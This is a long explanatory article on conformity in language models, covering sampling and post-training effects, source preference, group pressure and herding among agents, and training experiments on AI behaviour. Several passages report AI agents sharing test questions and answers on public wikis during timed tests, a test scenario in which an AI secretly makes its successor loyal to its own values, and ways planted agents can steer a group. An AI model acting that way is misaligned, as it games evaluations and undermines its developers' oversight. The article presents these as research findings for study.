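The formulas no longer match for longer answers, because the exponent acts on tokens rather than whole sentences. Suppose the 60% of the text in favour of early planting consists of ten equally common sentences that start with the same word, and the 40% in favour of late planting is a single sentence that starts with another. At a temperature of 0.5, the system picks the late sentence's first word, and so recommends late planting, 31% of the time. Raising the probabilities of whole sentences to the power 2 would instead favour late planting 82% of the time, because each early sentence has a probability of only 6%. If the early sentences all started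 with different words, as can happen when people agree but word their views differently, a low temperature would favour the minority view.

*The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2025) argues that next-token prediction itself favours dominant patterns and smooths over outliers. Low-temperature sampling does this, but the training objective doesn't, because it rewards a model for giving exactly 30% probability to a view that appears 30% of the time in the training text. Sourati and colleagues also point out that the training text overrepresents dominant languages and cultures, an imbalance that a model would reproduce even with an *f* of 1.

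### How ratings can raise the exponent

Post-training can have the same effect as a lower temperature. In a common method, developers train a reward model to predict people's ratings of answers, then adjust the language model so that its answers get higher rewards. A penalty limits how far it drifts from the base model, the version that pretraining produced.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, work out what happens if raters like typical text. In simplified notation, the reward for an answer *y* is

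*r*(*y*) = *u*(*y*) + α log *p*(*y*)

where *u*(*y*) is how good the answer really is, *p*(*y*) is its probability under the base model, and α is how much raters favour typical text. If β is the strength of the penalty, a standard result gives the best distribution for the trained model:

*q*(*y*) ∝ *p*(*y*) exp(*r*(*y*)/β)

Putting the reward into this expression turns the α term into another power of *p*(*y*):

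*q*(*y*) ∝ *p*(*y*)^(1 + α/β) exp(*u*(*y*)/β)

If several answers are equally good, the last factor is the same for all of them and cancels out, leaving the conformity formula with *f* = 1 + α/β. If α equals β, *f* is 2 and a 60/40 split becomes 69/31. Sampling from that model at a temperature of 0.5 raises the exponent from 2 to 4, and the split becomes 84/16.

Quality can outweigh this effect. If late planting is better by an amount equal to β, the trained model recommends it 55% of the time, even with an *f* of 2. The preference for typical text mostly matters when answers are about equally good, as is common with jokes and stories but rare with arithmetic.

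Raters may like a familiar phrase because it is easy to read, without knowing or caring how many other people use it. That preference would be a content bias rather than conformity.

To test whether raters favour typical text, Zhang and colleagues compared 6,874 pairs of answers that people had rated equally correct. The answer with the higher probability under a base model tended to get the higher helpfulness rating, and the estimates of α were 0.57 and 0.65 for the two base models. In four other collections of preferences, one rated by GPT-4 rather than people, the preferred answer was the more typical one 54% to 62% of the time.

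This is good evidence of a preference for typical text, but it doesn't give a value for *f*. The estimates of α use the average log-probability per token, but the derivation uses the log-probability of the whole answer. Equally correct answers may also differ in clarity, so some of the preference may be for clearer writing.

Zhang and colleagues also showed that post-trained models can still produce varied answers. When they asked a model five times for a joke about cars, it gave the same joke about a fork in the road each time. When they asked for several jokes along with their probabilities, it gave five different ones. Asking for several answers with probabilities made the answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse across poems, stories and jokes.

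### Repeating, exaggerating and converging

When many models give the same answer, it's tempting to conclude that they exaggerate what most people think. But there are three different possibilities:

- **Repeating a majority.** 60% of farmers favour early planting, and so do 60% of a model's answers.
- **Exaggerating a majority.** 60% of farmers favour early planting, and 84% or 100% of the answers do.
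- **Converging without a majority.** Farmers have no shared view on which day of the week to plant, but the models nearly all say Wednesday.

The Wednesday example is partly real. *Training language models for controlled stochasticity* reports that Qwen3 picks Wednesday about 80% of the time when asked for a random weekday. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports a stronger bias, with models choosing the same option more than 94% of the time on prompts that called for an even spread of answers. Exaggeration can't produce this from an even split, because equal shares remain equal at any value of *f*. On some prompts, the odds of the favoured option over another were more than a million to one, and even a temperature of 2 would only reduce such odds to about a thousand to one.

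It also matters whose majority a model exaggerates. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues compared models' answers to opinion polls with those of Americans. One OpenAI model trained on human feedback expressed over 99% approval of Joe Biden when the country was divided. Its answers were close to the most common views among liberals and moderates but left out the disagreement within those groups, so it exaggerated the views of only part of the population. The models in that study are now several generations old.

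### How similar the answers are

The best-known evidence that models give similar answers comes from Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*. They gave each model 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a motto, and collected 50 answers to each. They scored pairs of answers for similarity in meaning, with 1 as the maximum. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When 25 models were asked for a metaphor about time, most answers compared it to a river, and a smaller group compared it to a weaver.

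The models do repeat themselves, but much of the similarity in these scores comes from answering the same question. Answers to unrelated requests score only about 0.1, but any two sensible answers to the same request share a topic and much of their vocabulary. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) looked at answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs typically scored 0.70 to 0.72. Between 20% and 32% of them scored above 0.8, depending on how the researchers identified different ideas, compared with at least 61% of all pairs in the original study. Jiang and colleagues now describe the answers to unrelated requests as only a reference for the scale.

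Schaeffer and colleagues also had a language model label what each answer compared time to. Among 2,150 of the original answers, 90% mentioned a river and 3% mentioned weaving. Many other comparisons each appeared rarely. Answers about time were among the least varied of the twelve topics they tested.

Neither study shows whether the models exaggerate, because neither has a figure for how often people give the same answers. People have compared time to a river since antiquity. If 90% of people would make that comparison when asked, the models are repeating a majority view, but if 30% would, they are exaggerating a popular choice. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online but suspected that language models had written most of them.

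### One word at a time

Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, avoids similarity scores by asking for single words. He gave 105 models 96 requests, such as "Name a tree", eight times each. Oak made up 95% of the trees named, hammer 95% of the tools and rose 92% of the flowers. In the typical category, the most common answer made up 58% of responses.

For 20 categories, Parikh could compare the models' answers with lists of examples that psychologists collected from American students around 2004. On average, the most common answer made up 69% of the models' answers and 36% of the students' first answers. The models' answers were more concentrated in 18 of the 20 categories. When students listed trees, for instance, only 31% named oak first. A broader group of people would probably have varied even more.

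But the models often concentrate on something other than the human favourite. Parikh had full human results for 14 categories. He gave each model one vote, for its most frequent answer, and the models' favourite matched the students' in only five categories. The models mostly picked one plausible answer and dropped the others, and 92% of the votes went to answers that at least one student had given. For example, 14% of students named orange as their first fruit, but it appeared in only 3 of 828 model answers. Some differences are reasonable. Two thirds of the students named the United States as a country, presumably because they lived there, and the models almost never did.

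When Parikh asked models for any word at all, 46% of the answers were "serendipity". If the models had picked among the answers in proportion to how common each word is in general, the most common answer in each category would have had an average share of 12%, but he observed 63%. The models therefore weren't simply echoing common words, though they could still have been matching how often people give each answer to that particular question. For example, "potato" may be common in recipes but rare as a reply to "Name a vegetable".

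Asking for something unusual increases the variety of answers less than one might expect. In an earlier version of the census, with 44 models, 44% of the answers to "Name an unusual fruit" were durian and 34% were rambutan. The request changes the context, and the models then mostly name typical examples of unusual fruit.

Users also have limited control over the exponent. When Parikh set the temperature to zero, 47 of the 105 services behaved as before, including the services for every Claude model and every GPT model since GPT-5. Reasoning before answering makes answers more conventional. Of 25 models that let users turn reasoning off, 22 gave less typical answers without it.

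### Where the sameness comes from

A few developers publish their models at each stage of training, so Parikh could see when the models began to give the common answers. The table shows how often each model's answers matched the most common answer of the 105:

| Stage | Olmo 3.1 32B | Olmo 3 7B | Tülu 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| After pretraining and midtraining | 23% | 25% | 5% |
| After training on example answers | 54% | 37% | 22% |
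| After training on pairs of answers | 58% | 43% | 19% |
| After training on rewards | 57% | 42% | 18% |

The largest change comes when the model is trained on example answers. Part of this change is the model learning to answer at all, since a base model given "Name a tree" may just continue the text. To allow for this, Parikh also compared the probabilities each model gave to about six popular answers per category. The base models already ranked the overall favourite first in 56% to 68% of categories, compared with 17% expected by chance. Training on examples didn't raise that figure, but in the largest model it raised the favourite's share of the probability from 44% to 58%. If the other answers shared the rest equally, this increase would correspond to an *f* of about 1.4.

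So most of the preference seems to come from pretraining, and post-training seems to strengthen it. Fortier's and Samanta's teams reached similar conclusions using some of the same models. Liu's study instead attributes the effect to training on preferences, but it measured sameness within a single model's answers.

These results limit what the typicality argument can explain. Raters' preferences enter when a model trains on pairs of answers, and that stage changed one-word answers very little. They may matter more for jokes and stories. Training on example answers uses the same next-token rule as pretraining, which doesn't favour majorities. The examples themselves may be less varied than the web, particularly if a few language models wrote many of them. (Developers who share such examples could make their models alike for that reason alone.)

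A model can develop a favourite word without any human majority behind it, as the largest Olmo model did with "serendipity". Before post-training, it never gave this word in 199 attempts. After training on example answers, it gave the word 14% of the time, more often than any other. Only 395 of the 2.15 million examples contain the word, but in some of them the model uses a made-up tool for generating random words, and the tool returns "serendipity" most often. Parikh hasn't shown that these examples caused the change. The later stages of post-training reduced the word's share to 2%.

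Post-training doesn't have to make answers more uniform. DeepSeek's v3-0324 and v3.2 models descend from the same base model, but v3-0324 gave the same answer all eight times in 35 of the 96 categories, and v3.2 did so in 7. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that some models' answers are too varied rather than too similar, and that training on examples with the right proportions can correct either problem. Developers would have to decide whose proportions are right to do this for opinions.

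## Which sources and peers a trained model follows in context

Models give answers such as oak, Wednesday and time as a river when their context contains only a question. In everyday use, the context also includes search results, a user's files and messages from other AI systems, which the model's developers have seldom vetted. When two of these sources disagree, a model has to decide which to follow, much like the girl from the bedtime story when she meets strangers on a new playground.

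Children start choosing whom to believe early. In experiments that the psychologists Melissa Koenig and Paul Harris reported in 2005, preschoolers watched one adult name familiar objects correctly and another name them wrongly. The adults then gave different names for an object the children had never seen. Four-year-olds tended to believe the adult who had been right, but three-year-olds did not.

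Dan Sperber and colleagues named the wider ability "epistemic vigilance" in 2010. *Under the Influence* (2026), a paper on vigilance in AI agents, describes it as the capacity to monitor other people's reliability and motives. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) distinguish source-level vigilance, which concerns who is speaking, from content-level vigilance, which concerns whether what they say is consistent. A child uses source-level vigilance when she doubts the pirate captain because he lied earlier in the story, and content-level vigilance when she notices that his map puts the same island in two places.

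### Which documents win

To test whether models have preferences among sources, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, invented both the facts and the sources, so that nothing in a model's training could settle the matter. A typical item shows two tables about a fictional person that differ in one detail, such as her nationality. One table might come from the civil registry of an imaginary town and the other from a made-up social media user. The researchers measured

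preference = *P*(answer, with sources) − *P*(answer, without sources)

Suppose a model gives an answer a 50% probability without sources. If that probability rises to 65% when the registry supports the answer and the user supports a rival answer, the model's preference for the registry over the user is 15 points.

All 13 open models in the study preferred information with a source to information without one. When two tables both had sources, the models overall ranked government agencies first, newspapers second, and individuals last, whether those individuals were named people or social media users. Eleven of the 13 models preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual. All the models also leaned towards newspapers with a larger circulation and users with more followers. A person's age, gender or academic title made little difference.

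This resembles prestige bias, and the model applies it to sources that no developer has scored. The registry's name is a first-order cue, and the follower count is a second-order cue. Both are reasonable guides when a reader has no other information. But most of the models seldom chose "Can't be answered" when it was an option, even though they had no other information.

Models from different developers tend to share these preferences. *Source Preference in the Wild* (2026) tested 12 models as agents that search for papers, products and places to stay. For 10 of 12 common sources, no model preferred the source while another avoided it, and all 12 models preferred Walmart. Within the Qwen and Llama families, newer models had stronger preferences. Users who consult several models for a second opinion may therefore miss errors in a source that the models all prefer.

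### Counting copies instead of sources

The ranking turned out to be fragile. Schuster and colleagues set social media users, the weakest sources, against a government agency in three ways:

- **Two users, two tables.** Two different users supplied identical tables. All the models switched to the users' answer, and the average preference moved by 34 points.
- **Two users, one table.** A single table named both users as its source. The users still outnumbered the agency, but the models stayed with the agency, and the average preference moved by only 6 points.
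- **One user, two tables.** The same user supplied the same table twice. There was no majority, yet all the models switched again, and the average preference moved by 30 points.

Most of what looked like following the majority was therefore a response to repeated text. The models responded mostly to how many times a view appeared, whereas a learner with a conformist bias responds to how many people hold it. People have a milder version of this weakness, the illusory truth effect, in which hearing a claim again makes it seem more accurate. Even if a model's training text was deduplicated, its context may include the same press release from six websites.

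Telling the models to ignore simple repetition helped, though usually not enough to restore the original ranking. Training worked better. Schuster and colleagues trained a small Gemma model to answer with a repeated table as the original model had answered without the repetition. Combined with an instruction to consider credibility, this training cut the effect of repetition by almost 80%, and the model kept at least 72.5% of its original preferences among sources. All these tests required an immediate one-letter answer, so models that reason first might do better.

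### Recognising a poor source and using it anyway

A model may rank sources sensibly and still repeat the worst of them. Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025), in *The SMeL Test*, a test of media literacy, wrote documents about invented government agencies, crimes and disasters in the styles of sources from *Encyclopaedia Britannica* to fan fiction. They labelled each document with a web address and told the models to disregard untrustworthy ones. The table gives error rates for fan fiction in three tasks:

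| Model | Fan fiction is the only source, and the model repeats it | *Britannica* contradicts it, and the model fails to give *Britannica*'s answer | The model uses it in a factual summary despite having *Britannica* |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.8% | 24.3% | 29.5% |
| o4-mini (reasoning) | 96.7% | 2.3% | 33.5% |
| o3 (reasoning) | 99.8% | 2.8% | 48.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (reasoning) | 71.3% | 6.7% | 6.7% |

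When asked, all the models could say which sources were better. Ahdritz and Kleiman conclude that reasoning models do better at all three tasks, but these figures show a consistent advantage only where a good source contradicts a bad one. In summaries, o3 used the fan fiction more often than GPT-4o, which doesn't reason before answering. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro noted in its reasoning that fan fiction is not a factual source, but its summary still mentioned a grant programme that existed only in the story.

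Ahdritz and Kleiman suggest that the cause lies in pretraining. Models usually train on documents without source labels, so they have to tell sources apart by style. They also seldom see two documents on the same subject side by side. Putting web addresses in front of the training text might help models tell sources apart.

Pradhan and Goley found a similar gap in newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They showed six models a workplace chat in which an analyst's estimate differed sharply from everyone else's. In one version, the analyst claimed a margin of error of ±0.03 percentage points for customer retention from a sample of 2,400, when the true margin would be well over a point. When the models were shown only this claim and told to review the statistics, they identified the flaw at least 95% of the time. In the chat, the flaw did little to reduce the analyst's influence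 on them. Across three subjects, adding impossible statistics to a sound description of method increased the analyst's influence about 74% as much as adding valid statistics did.

Text that read like competent analysis influenced the models whether or not its numbers were possible. Technical language alone didn't have this effect, since jargon from the wrong field had no more influence than a bare claim. Instructions that listed the exact checks to make didn't solve the problem. When these instructions reduced a model's trust in impossible statistics, they also reduced its trust in valid ones.

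### Track records

In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) ran the closest test to Koenig and Harris's experiment. In each scenario, two sources disagree, and the text states how often each source's earlier reports proved correct. The researchers asked each model which source had the better record and, separately, which report it would support. They then swapped the two records and measured how far the model's choices moved. A score of 100 points means every choice switched to follow the better record, and 0 means the swap had no overall effect.

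| Model | Identifies the better record | Effect of swapping the records |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 points |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88 points |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 99% | 33 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6 points |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0 points |

Like the four-year-olds, GPT-6 Sol favored the source that had been right before, and it did so every time. Qwen3.8-27B could identify that source but didn't use this information when choosing whom to follow. A low score for following the previously accurate source isn't always a fault, because the scenarios also contained other evidence. GPT-5.4, for instance, responded strongly to whether reports came from independent observations, which is often reasonable.

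*Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) credits an earlier benchmark, Learn2Discern, with distinguishing between misjudging a source's reliability and failing to use a correct judgement. Most of the models in the table could only have failed in the second way, which may be easier to fix. When the researchers gave two other Qwen models an explicit rule for weighing evidence, the effect of swapping the records grew by 39 and 47 points.

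Models vary just as much in how they respond to a bare statement about a source's reliability. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) gave models a wrong hint on multiple-choice questions and said that its source was right 20%, 50% or 90% of the time. A Gemma model followed the hint in 1% of cases when the stated accuracy was 20%, and in 59% when it was 90%. A Qwen model followed it about a quarter of the time at every stated accuracy. A model can evidently learn to trust accurate sources selectively, but training a capable model doesn't guarantee that it will.

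### Group pressure

In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people which of three lines matched a fourth, after several actors had given the same wrong answer. People went along with the actors about a third of the time. This shows how much weight a learner gives to other people's answers compared with its own, though it is not conformist bias in the strict sense.

*A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (Rajasekaran and Vasileiou, 2026) adapts Asch's conformity test for six recent models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. Each model first filled the blank in a sentence 100 times, for example with an adjective for the destruction of a rainforest. It then chose between words, sometimes after being told that other participants had all chosen a word it had used less often.

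When the model already wrote the group's word at least 5% of the time, a single participant raised that word's share of the answers by an average of 22 percentage points, and ten participants raised it by 49. Words close in meaning to the model's favourite gained 30 points with ten participants, even though the model had never written them unprompted. Words with a quite different meaning gained nothing. Going from five participants to ten made little difference.

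The group's choice seems to shift the model between answers that were already plausible, more than it makes the model accept any answer. Suppose the group's choice multiplies a word's odds by ten. A word with a 20% chance rises to about 71%, while a word with a one in 10,000 chance rises only to about one in 1,000. Several words can also fit the same blank, so switching answers is not necessarily a mistake.

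It clearly is a mistake in the experiments of Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, who used questions with one correct answer. Seven other participants all gave the same wrong answer, and the researchers varied which group those participants belonged to. Some groups were real, such as AI systems and humans, and others were as arbitrary as "Group Blue" and "Group Green". The table shows how often 12 open models gave up their own answer for the majority's, with figures for people from a 1990 study by Dominic Abrams and colleagues:

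| The wrong majority belongs to | People | Models answering at once | Models reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|
| No stated group | 32% | 13.3% | 6.7% |
| The participant's own group | 58% | 16.7% | 8.1% |
| The other group | 8% | 7.6% | 5.6% |

The models conformed to the majority less than people did, and group membership affected them less, although the tasks were different. Reasoning halved the models' baseline conformity rate and removed most of the effect of group membership. Without reasoning, the rate fell from 13.3% to 4.2% when the majority had a different colour label from the model. Colour doesn't indicate who is right, so the models were discounting the majority for being outsiders.

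In Asch's work, one ally who gave the correct answer cut the rate at which people followed a wrong majority from about 32% to 5.5%. For models, an ally from the majority's own group made almost no difference. When the majority belonged to the model's group and the ally to the other group, the model followed the wrong majority more often (21.4%) than it did with no ally.

### Approval and borrowed prestige

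People conform for at least two reasons: they think others may know better (informational conformity), or they want to avoid conflict or be accepted (normative conformity). *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues, 2026) separated the two with a decision that has no right answer, whether a group should display a banana or an apple. Each model had a stated private preference, and a few colleagues argued for the other fruit.

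Four of the six models switched more often in a named ballot than in a secret one, although the colleagues' opinions carried the same information in both. Saying that the vote would count in a performance review increased switching in five of the six. The named ballot barely affected GPT-5.1, but the review affected it strongly. These results fit normative conformity, but they don't show that a model wants approval. Human writing contains many accounts of people who go along with colleagues when the boss is watching, and a model trained on it may be continuing that pattern.

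Bito and colleagues also ran something close to a test of prestige bias. They gave models a record of earlier meetings about wall paint and meeting times, in which several colleagues had backed one speaker, whose choice then won the vote by a wide margin. When the subject changed to fruit, four of the six models were more likely to follow that speaker's choice than a newcomer's. The evidence that people follow this general kind of prestige, which carries over from one subject to another, is weak.

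The admired speaker's record could also increase another speaker's influence. When the admired speaker had worn a green shirt, three of the six models were more likely to follow a different speaker in green, one was less likely to, and two never switched.

### Popularity that feeds on itself

In a group, each choice becomes evidence for the next chooser, so small preferences can build up. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) repeated Music Lab, an experiment in which people downloaded unfamiliar songs and could see how often others had downloaded each one. Their version used 13 language models and the lyrics of 48 newly generated songs. For each model, hundreds of agents took turns picking four songs, reading the lyrics and recommending those they liked. The researchers ran this in 16 separate "worlds" where agents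 could see earlier recommendations, and in one where they could not.

When they saw the counts, all the models shifted their recommendations away from those they made independently. By the study's main measure, this shift averaged about nine times the human figure when songs appeared in random order, and four times when the most popular came first. The choices of the first 30 agents in a world usually predicted a song's later success better than its independent appeal did. Egozi and Ram describe this buildup of early choices mathematically.

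In the human experiment, popularity moved closer to independent appeal over time in 15 of 16 worlds. The models' worlds did not consistently show this shift. Reasoning models and those with higher scores on a general capability index herded less, and GPT-5's herding was close to the human level. The comparison is rough because people heard the songs, while the models read lyrics.

Models may also copy without regard to results. In *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (2026), agents searched a grid and could see their neighbours' guesses. Language models copied a neighbour in 77% of rounds, compared with 54% for people. Their copying had the weakest link to payoff of any group in the study, so it showed little sign of success bias.

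### Agents on a public wiki

Experimenters decide what the models in these studies see. But in mid-2026, without any researcher planning it, thousands of AI agents taking timed tests discovered that they could edit some small public wikis, and used the pages to pass each other questions and answers. Each agent lasted about an hour and remembered nothing afterwards, so one group of agents could pass on what it learned to the next only through the pages.

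In *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*, De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026) used the complete record of edits to test how far the agents simply copied what was in view. They followed 1,201 usernames through three decisions.

The wiki had no index, only a feed of recent edits. Agents adding to an existing page chose it roughly in proportion to its share of the last 100 lines in the feed (slope 0.87, where 1 is exactly proportional). A page with a fifth of the lines got about a fifth of the choices. The number of agents who had already written on a page, a second-order cue, made little difference. Among pages equally visible in the feed, a few earlier authors roughly doubled a page's chances, but fifty helped no more than a few.

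Agents built usernames from pieces such as "Research", "Helper" and "Scout". If two in ten recent names contained "Scout", about two in ten newcomers used it too. The popular pieces changed from day to day, and only 6% of the pieces in new names had never appeared before.

To study how agents word their messages, the researchers tracked 17 pairs of competing forms, such as "R4" or "#4" for the fourth question in a test. The chance that an agent used a form rose with that form's share on the page, with a slope of 0.94 for terms coined on the wiki, 0.86 for typographic habits such as capital letters, and 0.79 for near-synonyms such as "deadline" and "horizon".

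The formula for wording is

*P*(A) = *a* + (1 − *a* − *b*)*x*

where *x* is the share of form A on the page, *a* is the chance of writing A when the page contains only B, and *b* is the chance of writing B when the page contains only A. These two minimum chances reflect the model's own habits. With both at 10%, an agent on a page where 80% of the uses are A writes A 74% of the time. A conformist would write it more than 80% of the time, so in this example the majority loses a little ground.

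Simulations with only copying and a little invention, and no role for prestige, quality or purpose, came close to the real record. In the simulation for names, each newcomer invented 7% of its pieces and copied the rest at random from the last 30 names. It produced 252 different pieces, compared with 256 on the wiki, and its most popular piece appeared 477 times, compared with 432. The agents' copying was unbiased, apart from habit and a strong preference for whatever was nearest. When the page and the recent feed favoured different wordings, the agents followed the page 72% of the time.

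The impressive fit is weaker evidence against prestige bias than it looks, because the usernames were new and short-lived and hardly anyone had a reputation to follow. The record also shows only what was in view, not what an agent read or why it acted. Agents working on the same test at the same time had reason to visit the same page and choose similar names, which would look like copying. The terms coined on the wiki are the best evidence of copying, because an agent was unlikely to come up with "R4" without having seen it.

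### Why the laboratory finds stronger conformity

Four months earlier, two of the same researchers had found something quite different. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, gave each agent in a simulated group a list of every other agent's opinion and asked which of two opinions it supported. They tested nine models on 100 pairs of opinions, from gun control to cats and dogs. The chance of choosing the first opinion followed an S-shaped curve,

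*P* = ½(1 + tanh[*β*(*m* + *h*)])

Here *m* is the share of agents who support the first opinion minus the share who support the second, *h* is the model's own leaning, and *β* is how strongly it follows the majority. Near an even split, *β* has the same effect as the conformity exponent *f*. If *β* is 2 and the model has no leaning, 69% of agents adopt the opinion of a 60% majority, the same share as when *f* is 2.

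When *β* is above 1, a group can get stuck on an opinion that its members would reject if they started from an even split. For a *β* of 2, this can happen if the absolute value of the leaning *h* is below about 0.27. One Gemma model met the condition on more than 60% of the opinion pairs, a Gemini model on about 60%, and a small GPT-5 model on about 30%. At least these models, then, often had a conformist bias in the strict sense.

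One likely reason for the difference is that the laboratory agents saw the whole list and had nothing else to consider, whereas a wiki agent picked up a wording while busy with a test. If the wiki agent copied a single example that happened to catch its attention, its chance of copying a wording would be proportional to how common that wording was, even if it would have strongly favoured the majority after counting all the examples. Similarly, a farmer who copies the first neighbour she meets is an unbiased copier, even if she would follow the majority after seeing what all her neighbours do.

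Averaging could also hide conformity on the wiki. Some agents may switch to a common form when it reaches 30% of the page, and others only at 70%. Each agent's curve would be steep, but their average would rise much more gradually.

The decisions also differed, since a group can agree on an opinion about gun control, whereas a username only has to be acceptable. The laboratory models had little or no chance to reason, and reasoning lowers conformity in other experiments. Temperature is a less promising explanation, because results barely changed between 0.1 and 0.5. The laboratory models ran at 0.2, and a setting near 1 might give different results.

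The effect of capability is also unsettled. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues report that more advanced models follow the majority more closely, whereas Hashemi and colleagues found that more capable models herd less. Models could judge the lyrics for themselves in the song task but saw only other agents' views in the opinion task, so a capable model had more information of its own to weigh against the majority in the song task. Showing the same models copies of real wiki pages, while controlling the share of each wording, would help to separate the effect of capability from that of the task.

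Either kind of copying leaves a group easy to steer. Under strong majority-following, an outsider has to push the group past a tipping point, which for some opinions takes planted agents equal to less than 10% of the group. Under proportional copying there is no tipping point, and whoever writes first has the most influence. On the wiki, new conventions such as names and procedures were the easiest to plant because the agents had no existing habits that conflicted with them. A human community usually includes a few people who remember how things were done before, but every agent on the wiki had arrived within the past few hours.

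## Removing bad examples and adding good ones: the training experiments

Developers can change which characters appear in a model's training text, though they can't vet every input it will receive after release. Parents do much the same when they choose books about people worth copying, tell cautionary tales and keep some things from their children. Researchers have tried versions of all three on language models by training similar models on different text and comparing their behavior.

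### Four corpora with different AIs

People have written a great deal about AIs that deceive their makers or refuse to be switched off. If an assistant takes after the characters it most resembles, as the persona view holds, this writing could make it behave worse. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested the idea on models with 6.9 billion parameters, which they trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and another 50 billion in midtraining. They prepared four corpora that differed in their text about AI:

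- **Ordinary.** They left the web text as it was.
- **Filtered.** They dropped documents that mentioned terms such as "HAL 9000" or "OpenAI", or that combined a word like "robot" with a word like "kills". This removed about 9% of the documents, many of them harmless.
- **Bad examples added.** About 1% of the text consisted of extra documents in which AIs behave badly.
- **Good examples added.** About 1% consisted of extra documents in which AIs behave well.

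Language models wrote the extra documents, in forms ranging from research papers to film summaries. In many of them, a well-behaved AI considers the harmful option before rejecting it.

The test had 4,174 scenarios, each with one acceptable and one harmful option. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor can either build in the goals its developers specified or secretly make the successor loyal to the AI's own values. The researchers told each model that it was an AI and counted how often it chose the harmful option. They asked every question with the options in both orders, so a model that always picked the first one would score 50%.

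The researchers had generated about 2,800 documents of each kind for 2,671 of the scenarios. They held out the other 1,503, generating no documents for them, to test whether what the models learned carried over to them. The table shows how often the models chose the harmful option. When testing the models after post-training, the researchers also instructed them to be helpful, honest and harmless.

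| Corpus | Main scenarios | Held-out scenarios | Main, after post-training | Held-out, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% | 34% | 31% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% | 28% | 23% |
| Bad examples added | 51% | 40% | 21% | 15% |
| Good examples added | 9% | 6% | 9% | 7% |

Adding good examples helped far more than removing text about AI. It helped just as much on the held-out scenarios, so the model had not simply memorised what to do in particular situations. The bad examples had a smaller effect, and before post-training they had none on the held-out scenarios. Adding good examples to the filtered corpus cut harmful choices on the main scenarios to 4%, but after post-training this model did little better than the one with good examples alone.

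The 45% for the ordinary corpus is close to what guessing would produce, and the model trained on that corpus was also the most likely to choose an option because of its position. The figure therefore doesn't measure how often the model preferred to rebel. Some of the improvement from good examples may have come from giving the model any clear account of what an AI would do.

### What lasted

All four models went through the same post-training, on about two million example conversations and then 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. The advantage from the good examples remained after this post-training and after further training on programming and multiple-choice questions, which often weakens a model's safety training.

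The benefit of adding good examples did not last when the models were trained on bad advice. Tice and colleagues trained each model on harmful medical tips, risky financial tips or reckless suggestions about extreme sports. Every model then began to give disturbing answers on unrelated subjects, much like the models that other researchers had trained on insecure code. The model with good examples recommended "absolute censorship" when asked what it would do as ruler of the world.

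Olmo 2 and Olmo 3, two open models of about the same size, also scored low without these documents added to their training. Under the same instructions, they chose the harmful option 8% and 13% of the time. They differ from the experimental models in many other ways, so the comparison can't show the reason for their low scores, but it does make the 34% for the ordinary corpus look like a weak baseline.

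Developers could use the method without starting from scratch. When Tice and colleagues added good examples only in the last 1% of training before post-training, harmful choices fell to 1%, then rose to 9% after post-training. That result matched the model that had seen good examples throughout, and it took about a tenth as many examples. Adding them only during midtraining worked less well, with harmful choices at 14% after post-training.

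The average score on seven standard tests of ability fell from 49% to 45% with good examples throughout training, and to 47% when they came late. Most of the larger drop came from two tests, one of school science and one of everyday physical reasoning. The model with bad examples throughout averaged 46%, so the good behaviour in the documents probably didn't cause the drop. At about $35,000 per model, the researchers could afford only one training run for each corpus, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

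### Why extra bad examples might help

The oddest result in the table is that the model with added bad examples, which was the worst of the four before post-training, afterwards made fewer harmful choices than the models trained on the ordinary and filtered corpora. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to correct in post-training when the model has a clear representation of it.

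The main evidence for this explanation comes from an experiment on offensive language. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, trained models with about a billion parameters on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan. They then tried several ways of making the models less offensive. One was steering, which finds a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to toxicity and pushes the activity the other way as the model writes. The table gives toxicity scores out of 100 on one of their two tests:

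| Method | Clean text only | With 10% from 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41 | 50 |
| An instruction to be respectful | 32 | 29 |
| Training on example answers | 39 | 38 |
| Training on pairs of answers | 39 | 27 |
| Weak steering | 36 | 16 |
| Strong steering | 20 | 3 |

Training on 4chan text made the untreated model more offensive, but it also made every method of reducing offensiveness work better. When 4chan text exceeded about 10% of the training data, the benefit of steering shrank.

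Li and colleagues explain this by how a model stores concepts. A model has more concepts than dimensions in which to represent them, so their directions overlap. The researchers measure the overlap of concept *i* with the others as

*E*ᵢ = max |*v*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ|

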